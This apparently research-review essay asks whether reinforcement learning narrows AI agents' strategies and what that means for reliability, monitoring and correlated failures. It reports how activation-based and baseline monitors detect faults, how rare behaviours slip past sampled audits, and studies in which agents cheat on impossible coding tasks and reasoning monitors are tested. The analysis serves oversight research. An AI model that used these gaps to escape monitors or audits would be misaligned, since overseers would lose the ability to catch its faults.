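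The figure measures breadth within a run. An agent finds more documents if it moves on from a failed query instead of repeating it. But an agent could make the same 50 well-chosen searches every time it receives a given question, and so have great breadth but no variety between runs. The report gives one example of variety between runs, in which the trained agent answered the same question after 57 steps in one attempt and after 7 in another. Two attempts at one question are too few to establish a pattern.

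Training also changed the agent's general behaviour. In most runs, it explored broadly and then gave an answer without checking it, whereas the original model more often searched at length and reached no answer. Part of this change is that fewer long searches failed to reach an answer. The trained agent also gave up early more often. A possible explanation given in the report is that it had learned a false link between short runs and correct answers.

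In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for everyday tasks such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets. The agent could type commands into a general-purpose shell or call tools made for particular services. RL cut the shell's share of tool calls from 22.6 to 13.9 per cent overall, and from 13.2 to 5.6 per cent in successful runs.

Shell calls were already less common in successful runs before RL, so training may have discouraged a less reliable method. Harder tasks may also need more shell commands. Because the shares pool many tasks, they cannot show whether the agent used to alternate between the shell and a dedicated tool on the same request, which narrowing would require. The comparison also starts after SFT on a stronger model's successful runs, so it misses any variety lost at that stage.

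### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities.

| Source | Setting | What it counts | Failures included? | Change during RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModeBench | Single answers | Different correct solutions | No | Down in 14 of 15 comparisons |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Think version | Single answers | Distance in meaning | Yes | Slightly up |
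| Zhai and colleagues | Agent | Exact query sequences | Yes | Up 13% |
| *KARL* | Agent | Documents found within a run | Yes | Up 8% and 37% |
| *OpenForge RL* | Agent | Share of calls to each tool | Reported both ways | Shell use down |

Measured variety depends on what counts as different. The number of possible exact query sequences grows quickly with the length of a run. Four wordings for each of three searches give 64 sequences. Coarser counts can miss a loss of variety. For example, Kim and colleagues report that their image agent's reasoning became more repetitive even when a bonus led it to zoom during every run.

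Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss of diversity occurred among correct outputs and how much came from having fewer wrong ones. When they compared only correct outputs, 83 per cent of the loss remained on a test of following formatting instructions, but only 38 per cent remained on a set of programming problems. A measure that includes failures can therefore exaggerate narrowing when training removes many kinds of error, or hide it when the agent starts to fail in new ways.

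**The starting checkpoint.** Diversity in the Think version of Olmo 3 rose slightly during RL but fell by 62 per cent over the whole training pipeline, so measuring only the RL stage would miss the loss. Earlier training can also affect what RL does later. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, gave the same GRPO training to two groups of command-line agents. During SFT, the first group had learned only to imitate actions, while the second had also learned to predict the computer's responses. The 8-billion-parameter agents in the second group kept more entropy during RL and solved 27.0 per cent of tasks at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 23.6 per cent for the first group. However, the extra entropy was in details such as file paths and command options, so it may reflect variants of a command more than different strategies.

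Zhai and colleagues argue that RL has more to discover when one step depends on another, because the original model may rarely combine the steps correctly. Their results fit this, since RL let the agent solve bridge questions that SFT did not. But the dependence also restricts the order of the steps, so RL can improve the agent a lot on such a task while having few strategies to preserve or remove. The request about Dana's meeting, by contrast, allows several opening moves.

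**Pressure for short runs.** Zhai and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, and their limit of five rounds left room for the two searches that a bridge question needs. A tighter limit would discourage longer strategies, as a penalty for each round does. Runs can also shorten without an explicit penalty. In *KARL*, where the reward depended on the outcome, the average run fell from 51.1 to 36.3 steps on questions that the original model always answered correctly.

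### A comparison that would decide between them

A decisive experiment would start with an agent that already completes each test task by at least three strategies. The researchers would train copies of it in five ways:

- SFT on one strategy per task;
- SFT on several strategies per task, with the same number of example runs;
- RL alone;
- SFT on one strategy, followed by RL;
- SFT on several strategies, followed by RL.

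The researchers would save each copy at regular intervals and compare copies with similar success rates, so that an agent that had barely learned would not be mistaken for one that had kept its variety. For every task, they would draw the same number of successful runs and label each run by the order of its actions. They would include tasks whose steps depend on one another and tasks whose steps do not. They would repeat the RL stages with a plain pass/fail reward and with a small deduction per round, using several random seeds for each.

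If Zhai and colleagues are right, the copy trained by RL alone should keep most of its strategies as it improves, and SFT on one strategy should remove most strategies before RL begins. If RL itself is responsible, the copy given several strategies in SFT should lose them during RL, even with the pass/fail reward. A loss that appears only with the deduction per round would suggest that the reward is the cause, in which case a developer could avoid the loss without changing the training method.

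## The view that uniform agents are more dependable and easier to monitor

People who check an agent's work may welcome its use of a single strategy, whichever stage of training produced it. If a calendar agent always asks the user before it moves a meeting, a reviewer knows where in the log to find the question and can treat any run without it as suspect. Some researchers count such repeatability as part of reliability. Their evidence is stronger for consistent results than for a single strategy, and an agent can achieve consistent results with several strategies or get inconsistent results with one.

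### Consistency as part of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues take their standard from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where control software has to respond the same way every time. They measure consistency in an agent's results, actions and resource use.

Outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, averaged over tasks, where *p* is the share of repeated runs on a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five on a task scores 0.04. An agent that succeeds in all five scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, because both are predictable.

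Trajectory consistency measures how similar an agent's actions are across runs. One version compares how often each type of action occurs in each pair of runs. The other compares the order of the actions. It counts the edits needed to turn one run's list of actions into the other's, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the average across pairs from 1. Suppose the calendar agent reads the calendars, writes to the user and updates the entry, and in another run swaps the last two steps. The two runs score 1 on the mix of actions but 0.33 on order, because it takes two edits to turn one three-action list into the other.

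The researchers gave 15 commercial models five attempts at each task in two benchmarks: GAIA, whose questions require browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, which removes one large source of variation. Even so, models often solved a task in one run and failed it in another. They took similar types of action each time but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

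These comparisons are between models, so they don't show how RL changed any of them. They suggest that commercial agents do not follow one fixed procedure, although some of the variation in the order of steps may be trivial, such as which of two calendars the agent opens first.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that varied sequences make audits harder. This may well be true, but they did not test it by having anyone audit the runs. They accept that variety can be desirable. A brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that tries several routes may cope better with unexpected obstacles. They therefore let developers leave trajectory consistency out of the overall score.

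The best argument for consistency concerns results. Of two agents with the same accuracy, one may always fail on the same tasks and the other on different tasks each time. A company can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but it cannot do this with the second. A single strategy is neither necessary nor sufficient for consistent results. A calendar agent that moved every meeting correctly using four different strategies would have perfectly consistent results, while one that always read the calendars first would still fail unpredictably if the calendar service were unreliable.

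### Whether changing plans cause failures

If switching between strategies makes results unreliable, keeping to one strategy should make them more reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop software. Results on this benchmark are very unreliable. An agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78 per cent of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36 per cent in all ten.

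In one experiment, the researchers removed the randomness from how three smaller models chose words. They then also had each model write a plan for each task and follow that plan in every run. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed in all three runs.

| Setting | Qwen3-VL-8B | OpenCUA | UI-TARS-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 22.2% | 12.5% | 15.2% |
| No random sampling | 16.6% | 18.0% | 20.5% |
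| No random sampling, one fixed plan | 21.9% | 18.8% | 16.9% |

The fixed plan helped Qwen recover from the harm of removing randomness, made almost no difference to OpenCUA, and erased most of UI-TARS's gain. A plan written before the agent has tried the task may be bad, and an agent that always follows a bad plan will fail on every attempt.

Another experiment drew the plan from experience. The researchers first rewrote the instructions to state exactly what would count as success. They then ran three stronger models several times, summarised what had worked and what had gone wrong, and gave each model a plan based on that summary. After further runs, they revised the plan. These are again the shares of tasks completed in all three runs:

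| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clarified, with a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Clarified, with the revised plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that variability in strategy is a key cause of unreliability. The plans drawn from experience helped GPT-5 and Kimi but hurt Claude at first. The researchers suspect this happened because Claude often works by writing code, and their summaries missed what the code had changed.

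A plan from earlier runs makes runs more alike, but it also gives the agent information about which approach worked, taken from the benchmark's own record of successes. A fixed plan without that information had little effect, so the information probably mattered more than the uniformity. This comparison is indirect because the two experiments used different models.

Clarifying the task helped all three models, and for GPT-5 and Claude it helped more than the plans did. The rewritten instructions drew on the benchmark's scoring code, so a real user's clarification might help less. Still, in the case of Dana's meeting, an agent may gain more reliability from finding out which day the user wants than from taking the same steps every time.

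### The same habits across tasks

Monitoring usually covers one run each of many different requests, so repeatability on a single task may be of limited use. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) measured consistency within and across tasks in 9,191 runs by six software-engineering agents.

They described each run by 12 features, such as its length, its share of errors and how often the agent edited files. They trained a classifier to predict success from these features, then recorded how much each feature pushed the prediction up or down for each run. Two runs count as similar if the same features affected their predictions in the same direction. The score is the average similarity over pairs of runs, with a maximum of 1.

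Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.83 across all its runs and 0.81 on repeated attempts at the same task. An agent built on the largest Llama model scored 0.07 across all runs but 0.35 on repeated attempts. The Llama agent's runs were moderately similar within a task but had almost nothing in common across tasks, so a monitor that learned what was normal from some tasks would have had little basis for judging the agent's behavior on the next.

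The size of the gap depends heavily on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the commercial models' advantage disappeared. The Llama agents also shared the same surrounding software, which may explain part of the difference. The features record the outline of a run, so two runs with similar scores may still differ in whether the agent consulted anyone.

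Consistency did not guarantee success. GPT-4o and the largest Llama agent each solved about a quarter of their tasks, though their consistency scores were 0.81 and 0.07. Banerjee and Raichura point out that an agent can be perfectly consistent and still unreliable if it fails every task in the same way.

### What a monitor gains

Many monitors compare a new run with a record of normal ones. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a monitor that finds stable units of behaviour in an agent's runs and checks whether each new run satisfies the conditions attached to them. On the paper's own benchmark, the monitor detected anomalies better than general-purpose language models did. *TrajAD* (2026) also reports that general-purpose models struggle to tell abnormal runs from normal ones, and that a model trained on examples of both does better. Both results suggest a monitor benefits from knowing how the agent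 usually behaves.

The detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) shows why uniform behaviour could make failures easier to detect. At each step, it records the model's activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next output. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of each number using only successful runs. To score a new step, it measures how many standard deviations each number lies from its mean, then averages these distances. The run's score is that of its most unusual step.

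Dividing by the standard deviation makes a given departure stand out more when successful runs vary less. With step count as a simpler measure, suppose the calendar agent's successful runs average six steps and a faulty run takes ten. If the agent mixes long and short strategies, with a standard deviation of four steps, the faulty run is one standard deviation above the mean and looks ordinary. If it always asks first, with a standard deviation of one step, the faulty run is four standard deviations above the mean.

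A narrower baseline could also reduce false alarms, which matter a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose 100 runs in 10,000 fail and a monitor catches half of them. If it also flags 10 per cent of the good runs, a reviewer has to read 1,040 runs to find those 50 failures. At 1 per cent, the reviewer has to read only 149.

Naagarajan and Streif tested their detector on 660 runs of simulated customer service, 64 of which had succeeded. They measured its performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

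| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of activations from successful runs | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of transcript | 0.64 |
| Distance of text from successful runs | 0.55 |
| A language model's judgement | 0.43 |

The activations were the best signal, but counting steps did nearly as well. The detector's score fell to 0.62 on a set of failures with no tool errors. Most failures in this test were omissions, where the agent stopped early and handed the customer to a human, and successful runs could end the same way. Comparing runs with a baseline works poorly when the agent fails by doing what it normally does, and an agent with one habit may often fail that way. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the detector to decide which runs a person reads first.

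Reviewers also have less to learn about a uniform agent. Suppose one strategy goes wrong in 5 per cent of the runs that use it. If the agent always uses that strategy, a sample of 20 runs has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one failure. If the agent divides its runs evenly among four strategies, the chance is 22 per cent. The uniform agent's fault is easier to find partly because it affects four times as many runs.

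Once someone has found a fault, the developer has to reproduce it. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that varying behaviour makes automatic tests pass on one run and fail on the next, and makes failures in live use intermittent and hard to trace. If a fault appears in one rerun out of 20, the developer needs 59 reruns for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again, and about as many clean runs to be confident that it is fixed. If it appears in nine reruns out of ten, two reruns are enough.

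### Monitor accuracy during reinforcement learning

If uniform agents are easier to monitor and RL makes agents more uniform, monitors should become more accurate as RL proceeds. Two groups have tracked accuracy during training for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Both used the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate as their main measure. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of misbehaviour and correctly clears 90 per cent of everything else scores 0.72, and random guessing scores 0.25.

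*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) tested early versions of OpenAI o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max at intervals during RL. The tests ranged from multiple-choice questions with misleading hints to impossible coding tasks that agents could pass only by cheating. Monitor accuracy rose early in training and then stayed mostly steady, except for a noticeable drop midway through GPT-5.1 Codex Max's training.

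These changes largely followed the length of the reasoning, since models that wrote more gave the monitor more to read. Guan and colleagues did not measure how varied the models' behaviour was, so the early rise may have been unrelated to narrowing. Some of their mathematics and physics problems come with a list of every known way to reach the answer. Researchers could use these lists to test whether monitors do better when a model always takes the same route.

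Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, come closer to linking uniformity with ease of monitoring. They trained two small models with GRPO and tracked monitor accuracy and the entropy of the models' responses on single-answer questions. In most of the tests, they put a hint in the question and asked a monitor whether the hint had influenced the answer. Lower-entropy versions of a model usually had reasoning that was easier to monitor. For one model on medical questions, the correlation between entropy and monitorability was −0.82. Xiong and colleagues suggest that RL may have narrowed the model to a smaller set of reasoning patterns that a monitor can follow more easily.

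Average monitor accuracy was also higher after training on easy problems (0.39) than after training on hard ones (0.21). Xiong and colleagues think that a model which rarely succeeds gets too little reward to settle on a consistent pattern. But the model trained on hard problems also learned less, which alone could explain the difference.

The correlation has a similar weakness, because entropy and monitor accuracy can both change as training proceeds without one causing the other. Entropy can also fall because the model fails less or standardises its wording. Training on science questions also made one of the models harder to monitor on code. Models that were easier to monitor attended more to the question and often less to their own reasoning when they wrote the answer. Since the test puts its hint in the question, part of the gain in monitor accuracy may reflect closer attention to hints.

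Training can also improve monitoring directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) added a training stage that increases the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output, and monitors then predicted unsafe behaviour better. This gain does not depend on uniformity. If the calendar agent asks first in half its runs and acts first in the rest, but always writes down which it is about to do, a monitor that reads the reasoning can predict every run. If the agent always asks first, its reasoning carries no information about that choice, because the choice never varies.

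No study appears to have varied how uniform an agent is while holding its success rate constant, and then measured how well a monitor performed. The argument that uniform agents are easier to monitor is therefore based on how detectors work and on correlations from single-answer tasks.

### When disagreement reveals errors

Uniformity removes one way to detect errors. If a task has a single right answer and an agent gives different answers on two attempts, a monitor can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the right answer.

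Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured whether agents are more accurate when they act consistently. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. The agent could search for paragraphs, open them and give an answer. For each question, Mehta counted the different sequences of actions across the ten runs, then compared accuracy on questions with at most two sequences and questions with at least four. The table's last two columns give the results when the agent runs three times and answers only if all three runs agree.

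| Model | Sequences per question | Accuracy, two or fewer | Accuracy, four or more | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy when three runs agree | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |

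All four models were more accurate where they were more consistent, partly because hard questions cause both errors and varied behaviour. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link remained for three models but vanished for Claude, which answered most questions both consistently and correctly.

Making an agent more consistent would not necessarily make it more accurate. In these runs, the models were consistent mainly on questions they could answer. If training made an agent equally consistent on questions it could not answer, its errors would remain, but inconsistency would no longer be a sign of them.

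Requiring three runs to agree raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for three of the four models, but left about four questions in ten unanswered. The requirement hardly helped Gemini, whose runs often reached the same wrong answer through different actions. But the number of different action sequences predicted Gemini's errors well, with an AUROC of 0.78, the highest of the four models. If those runs had also taken the same actions, the number of sequences would not have revealed the errors either.

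The warning of errors was weakest for Claude, the most consistent model, with an AUROC of 0.62. Mehta classed 61 per cent of Claude's errors as consistent, compared with 25 per cent for Llama, the least consistent model. An error counted as consistent if the agent took at most two routes and the majority answer was wrong. Some of these errors were right answers in a form the scoring did not recognise. The figures also come from four different models, so they do not show that RL made Claude's errors more repeatable.

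If a rerun repeats an error 50 per cent of the time, comparing two runs exposes half the errors. If it repeats the error 90 per cent of the time, the comparison exposes a tenth. Three reruns raise these shares to 88 and 27 per cent if each has the same chance of repeating the error, but extra reruns don't help if the 90 per cent consists of errors that the agent makes every time. Taking a majority vote among three runs improved accuracy by no more than two percentage points for any of Mehta's models, because so many errors were systematic.

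Repetition therefore makes an error harder for a developer to find by comparing runs, but easier to reproduce once someone has noticed it. If an error recurs in nine reruns out of ten, comparing two runs will miss it nine times out of ten because both runs contain it.

Disagreement between runs predicted the models' errors better than their stated confidence did. On a set of 100 questions, disagreement had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.74, while stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55, which is about chance.

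Comparing three runs costs three times as much as doing one. The agent also cannot move Dana's real meeting three times to see whether the results match, so it would need copies of the calendars and a simulated user. Mehta's reruns could not interfere with one another because the tools only read a fixed set of paragraphs. Whether those runs had matched up to the second step predicted the final result little better than chance, so a warning based on disagreement may come too late to stop an irreversible action.

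Before RL, two successful runs of the calendar agent used different strategies 70 per cent of the time, so a monitor that flagged every difference in strategy would have raised frequent false alarms. After RL, the strategies differed 18 per cent of the time. When an agent has several acceptable strategies, it is more useful for a monitor to compare the finished calendars than the steps that produced them.

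### What an audit misses

An auditor who reads a random sample of runs can judge only the strategies that appear in it. A rare strategy can be missing from that sample, just as it can be missing from a group of runs during training.

| Share of runs using the strategy | Chance that 20 reviewed runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.3% | 11 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
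| 3% | 54% | 99 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

If an agent uses four strategies equally often, an audit of 20 runs will almost certainly include any given one. If training has made one strategy dominant and cut another to 3 per cent of runs, the same audit is more likely to miss the rare strategy than to find it.

If the calendar agent asks first in 97 per cent of runs and acts first in the rest, an auditor who reads 20 runs may well conclude that it always asks, and that nobody needs to check whether users hear about changes in time to reverse them. At 10,000 requests a day, the agent would change about 300 calendars a day without asking, and nobody would be checking whether the users found out in time.

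This argument applies only to nearly uniform agents, because a completely uniform agent has no rare strategy to miss. But in the theoretical models of RL, a strategy's probability shrinks without reaching zero, so training is more likely to make a strategy rare than to eliminate it.

If the company keeps complete logs, auditors can search for specific behavior as well as sample runs at random. A program can find every run in which the agent changed the calendar before writing to the user, and the auditor can read those first. This works well for an agent with one dominant habit, because there are few exceptions to read. However, the program finds only the differences that someone thought to look for. An anomaly detector doesn't need a list of differences, but it will flag harmless exceptions along with harmful ones.

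The number of runs an auditor needs also depends on why the strategy is rare. If the agent acts first at random in 3 per cent of runs, the auditor needs many runs, whatever the requests. If it always acts first on the 3 per cent of requests marked urgent, and never otherwise, a single urgent request will reveal the habit. When an agent behaves the same way every time it receives a given request, the auditor can use every run to test a different kind of request.

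## The view that uniform agents fail together

When every run of an agent follows the same steps, anything that breaks one of those steps can break every run. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem, "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Even a modest correlation between failures removes much of the protection that a second check or attempt seems to give.

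### How correlation weakens a second check

Suppose two monitors review every run of the calendar agent, and each misses 10 per cent of the faulty runs. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 per cent. In general, if two checks have error rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both err is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

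If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of faulty runs and their misses have a correlation of 0.25, 3.25 per cent of faulty runs get past both, compared with 1 per cent if the monitors were independent. A more accurate pair can let fewer faults through even if it is less independent. If each monitor misses 5 per cent and the correlation is 0.5, only 2.6 per cent get past both.

Correlation also reduces what anyone can learn from repeated attempts. If every pair of results has correlation ρ, an average of *n* results is only as precise as an average of

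*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten attempts at a correlation of 0.25 carry the information of about three. Further attempts add less and less, and even an unlimited number would carry the information of only four.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote among the outputs. The method should be highly reliable if the programs fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

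Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If they had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Students at both universities made the same faults, though they had been told not to discuss the work. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited.

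Differences in difficulty are enough to produce correlated failures. Let θ be the chance that a program fails on a particular input. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ<sup>2</sup>. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

(average θ)<sup>2</sup> + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently across the whole set of inputs, only the first term would remain. Suppose nine inputs in ten are so easy that no program fails, and on the tenth each program fails half the time. Each program then fails on 5 per cent of inputs, and two programs fail together on 2.5 per cent, ten times the 0.25 per cent that independence predicts, even though neither programmer copied from the other.

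Using different methods can help if each method has trouble with different inputs. For methods A and B, the chance that both fail is

(average θ<sub>A</sub>) × (average θ<sub>B</sub>) + covariance of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>

The covariance between the failures of two different strategies can be zero or even negative. A calendar agent that reads both calendars has trouble when the calendar service is down, while one that asks the user has trouble when the user is away. If outages and absences rarely coincide, the two strategies rarely fail together, whereas two copies of the same strategy share the same cause of failure.

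Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

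Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle. Even when two failing programs were written in different programming languages, they often failed on exactly the same inputs (81 of 146 pairs). *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore measures how differently programs are written separately from whether they fail on the same inputs.

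Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and a vote easily overrules one bad member. When two members of a group shared the geometry mistake, they outvoted the third.

### When one strategy stops working

A similar calculation applies when something outside the agent changes, such as a calendar service altering its login or a company blocking messages to people outside it. Suppose each change disables one of four strategies at random, and the agent keeps using its usual mix.

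An agent that uses all four strategies equally fails in 25 per cent of runs after each change. An agent that uses only one strategy fails in every run after one change in four, and in no runs after the other three. Over many changes, both agents fail in 25 per cent of runs on average. The calendar agent from the earlier example falls between these extremes.

| Agent | Runs that fail, depending on which strategy stops working | Average | Correlation between two runs' failures |
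|---|---|---|---|
| Four strategies, used equally | 25% in every case | 25% | 0 |
| Calendar agent before RL | 40%, 30%, 20% or 10% | 25% | 0.07 |
| Calendar agent after RL | 90%, 10%, 0% or 0% | 25% | 0.76 |
| One strategy | 100%, 0%, 0% or 0% | 25% | 1 |

The correlations follow from pairwise strategy diversity, *D*. Two runs both fail only if they use the same strategy, which has probability 1 − *D*, and the change disables that strategy, which has probability 1/4. The correlation is therefore 1 − 4*D*/3. Losing variety leaves the average harm unchanged here but concentrates it in fewer, larger incidents.

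Large incidents are easier to notice. A reviewer who reads five runs after a change has a 76 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure from the agent with four strategies. For the agent with one strategy, the chance is 100 per cent whenever the change affects the agent.

If the company stops the agent as soon as a reviewer sees a failure, the uniform agent can do less harm. Suppose reviewers read one run in 50. Once either agent starts failing, it fails 50 times on average before they read a failed run. The agent with four strategies starts failing after every change, but the uniform agent does so after only a quarter of them, so they average 50 and 12.5 failures per change. However, the company can keep running the agent with four strategies by telling it to avoid the broken one, while the uniform agent has no other strategy to use.

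Variety helps when an agent can detect a failure and try again. If an agent with four strategies picks one afresh for each attempt, it fails twice in a row in 6.25 per cent of cases. The uniform agent fails again whenever its one strategy is down, so its average failure rate stays at 25 per cent.

Failures can also do more harm when they happen together than when the same number are spread out. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests a day and staff can repair 300 failures a day. The varied agent fails on 250 requests after each change, so staff can repair them all. After a change that disables the uniform agent's strategy, all 1,000 requests fail and 700 go unrepaired. All copies of the uniform agent have the same weakness, so every customer needs help on the same day.

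The example assumes that each strategy is equally likely to stop working. RL may have settled on a more reliable one. If only one change in ten disables it, the uniform agent fails in 10 per cent of runs on average instead of 25 per cent. But RL selects strategies that worked in training, and these may not withstand changes that never occurred there. The example also assumes that the strategies share no weak point. All four of the calendar agent's strategies end by updating the calendar, so they all fail if the update tool breaks.

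### Correlated attempts by one agent

Runs can also fail together, or separately, for reasons unrelated to the choice of strategy. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that, after RL, command-line agents that had learned to predict the computer's responses solved slightly more tasks than those that had learned only to imitate actions. Model judges, which did not know which agent had produced each run, counted only 1.5 to 1.9 strategies per solved task, with little difference between the agents.

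A blinded review of 12 successful runs, from tasks where the agents' results differed, suggested another explanation. Eight came from less correlated executions of the same procedure, two from trying different settings, such as the amount of memory for a virtual machine, and two from persistence. On a task of building a small data-storage service, for example, the agents followed the same overall procedure, but one agent's attempts failed at more varied points and more often reached the end.

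The calendar agent could show the same pattern. It might always ask first, then misread the reply in one run and enter the wrong date in another. Several attempts would probably include a success. If it made the same date error every time, more attempts would not help. Counting strategies would not distinguish these cases. Twelve runs are too few to show how common each cause is, and the comparison is between two starting points for RL, not between an agent before and after RL.

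The same experiment includes success rates from before RL. The chance that two attempts at a task both succeed is twice the success rate for one attempt minus the rate of at least one success in two attempts. That chance and the success rate for one attempt give the correlation between attempts, pooled over the 89 tasks in the test.

| Agent | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 16 | Correlation between attempts |
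|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, actions only | 9.2% to 12.3% | 24.7% to 23.6% | 0.47 to 0.67 |
| 8B, actions and responses | 7.9% to 11.0% | 22.5% to 27.0% | 0.46 to 0.59 |
| 4B, actions only | 4.5% to 5.6% | 16.9% to 18.0% | 0.42 to 0.49 |
| 4B, actions and responses | 4.4% to 7.2% | 18.0% to 19.1% | 0.43 to 0.63 |

The correlation rose during RL in all four cases. After RL, the agent in the first row succeeded in a larger share of its attempts but solved slightly fewer tasks when given 16 attempts at each, because its successes were concentrated on fewer tasks.

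This is still weak evidence that narrowing makes agents fail together. The correlation rises whenever an agent becomes reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do and keeps failing the others. Rabanser and colleagues would count much of that change as better outcome consistency. Success rates rose as well, so greater skill and lost variety could each explain part of the increase in correlation.

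Copies of one model can also give the same answer when they are rewarded for giving different ones. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models for simple answers, such as a letter or a city. When pairs were rewarded for differing, two copies of the same model still matched 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for two people. When pairs were rewarded for matching, the copies matched 72 per cent of the time and people 31 per cent. The models often reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure, but two copies could choose the same obscure answer. Raising the temperature reduced the matches, but the copies still matched more often than people did.

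These were single-answer games with no communication between players, and they did not compare models before and after RL. Still, the results suggest that telling two copies of a reviewer to look in different places is not enough to make them independent.

### Errors shared between models

A company might instead use a different developer's model as the second check. Several studies have found that this adds less independence than one would expect from the number of models.

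Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared error, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score called CAPA:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent of them by chance. If they agree on 91 per cent, the score is 0.5. On questions with more options, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and also accounts for the probability each model gave each option.

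By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 per cent correct, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

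Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. Pairs of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies.

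The 33 per cent baseline assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. If mistaken models choose one option 70 per cent of the time and the other two 15 per cent each, two independent models will give the same answer about 54 per cent of the time when both are wrong. Much of the agreement could therefore come from the questions, as it could in the 1986 experiment. Whatever causes the agreement, a monitor that makes the same mistake as the agent will approve that mistake.

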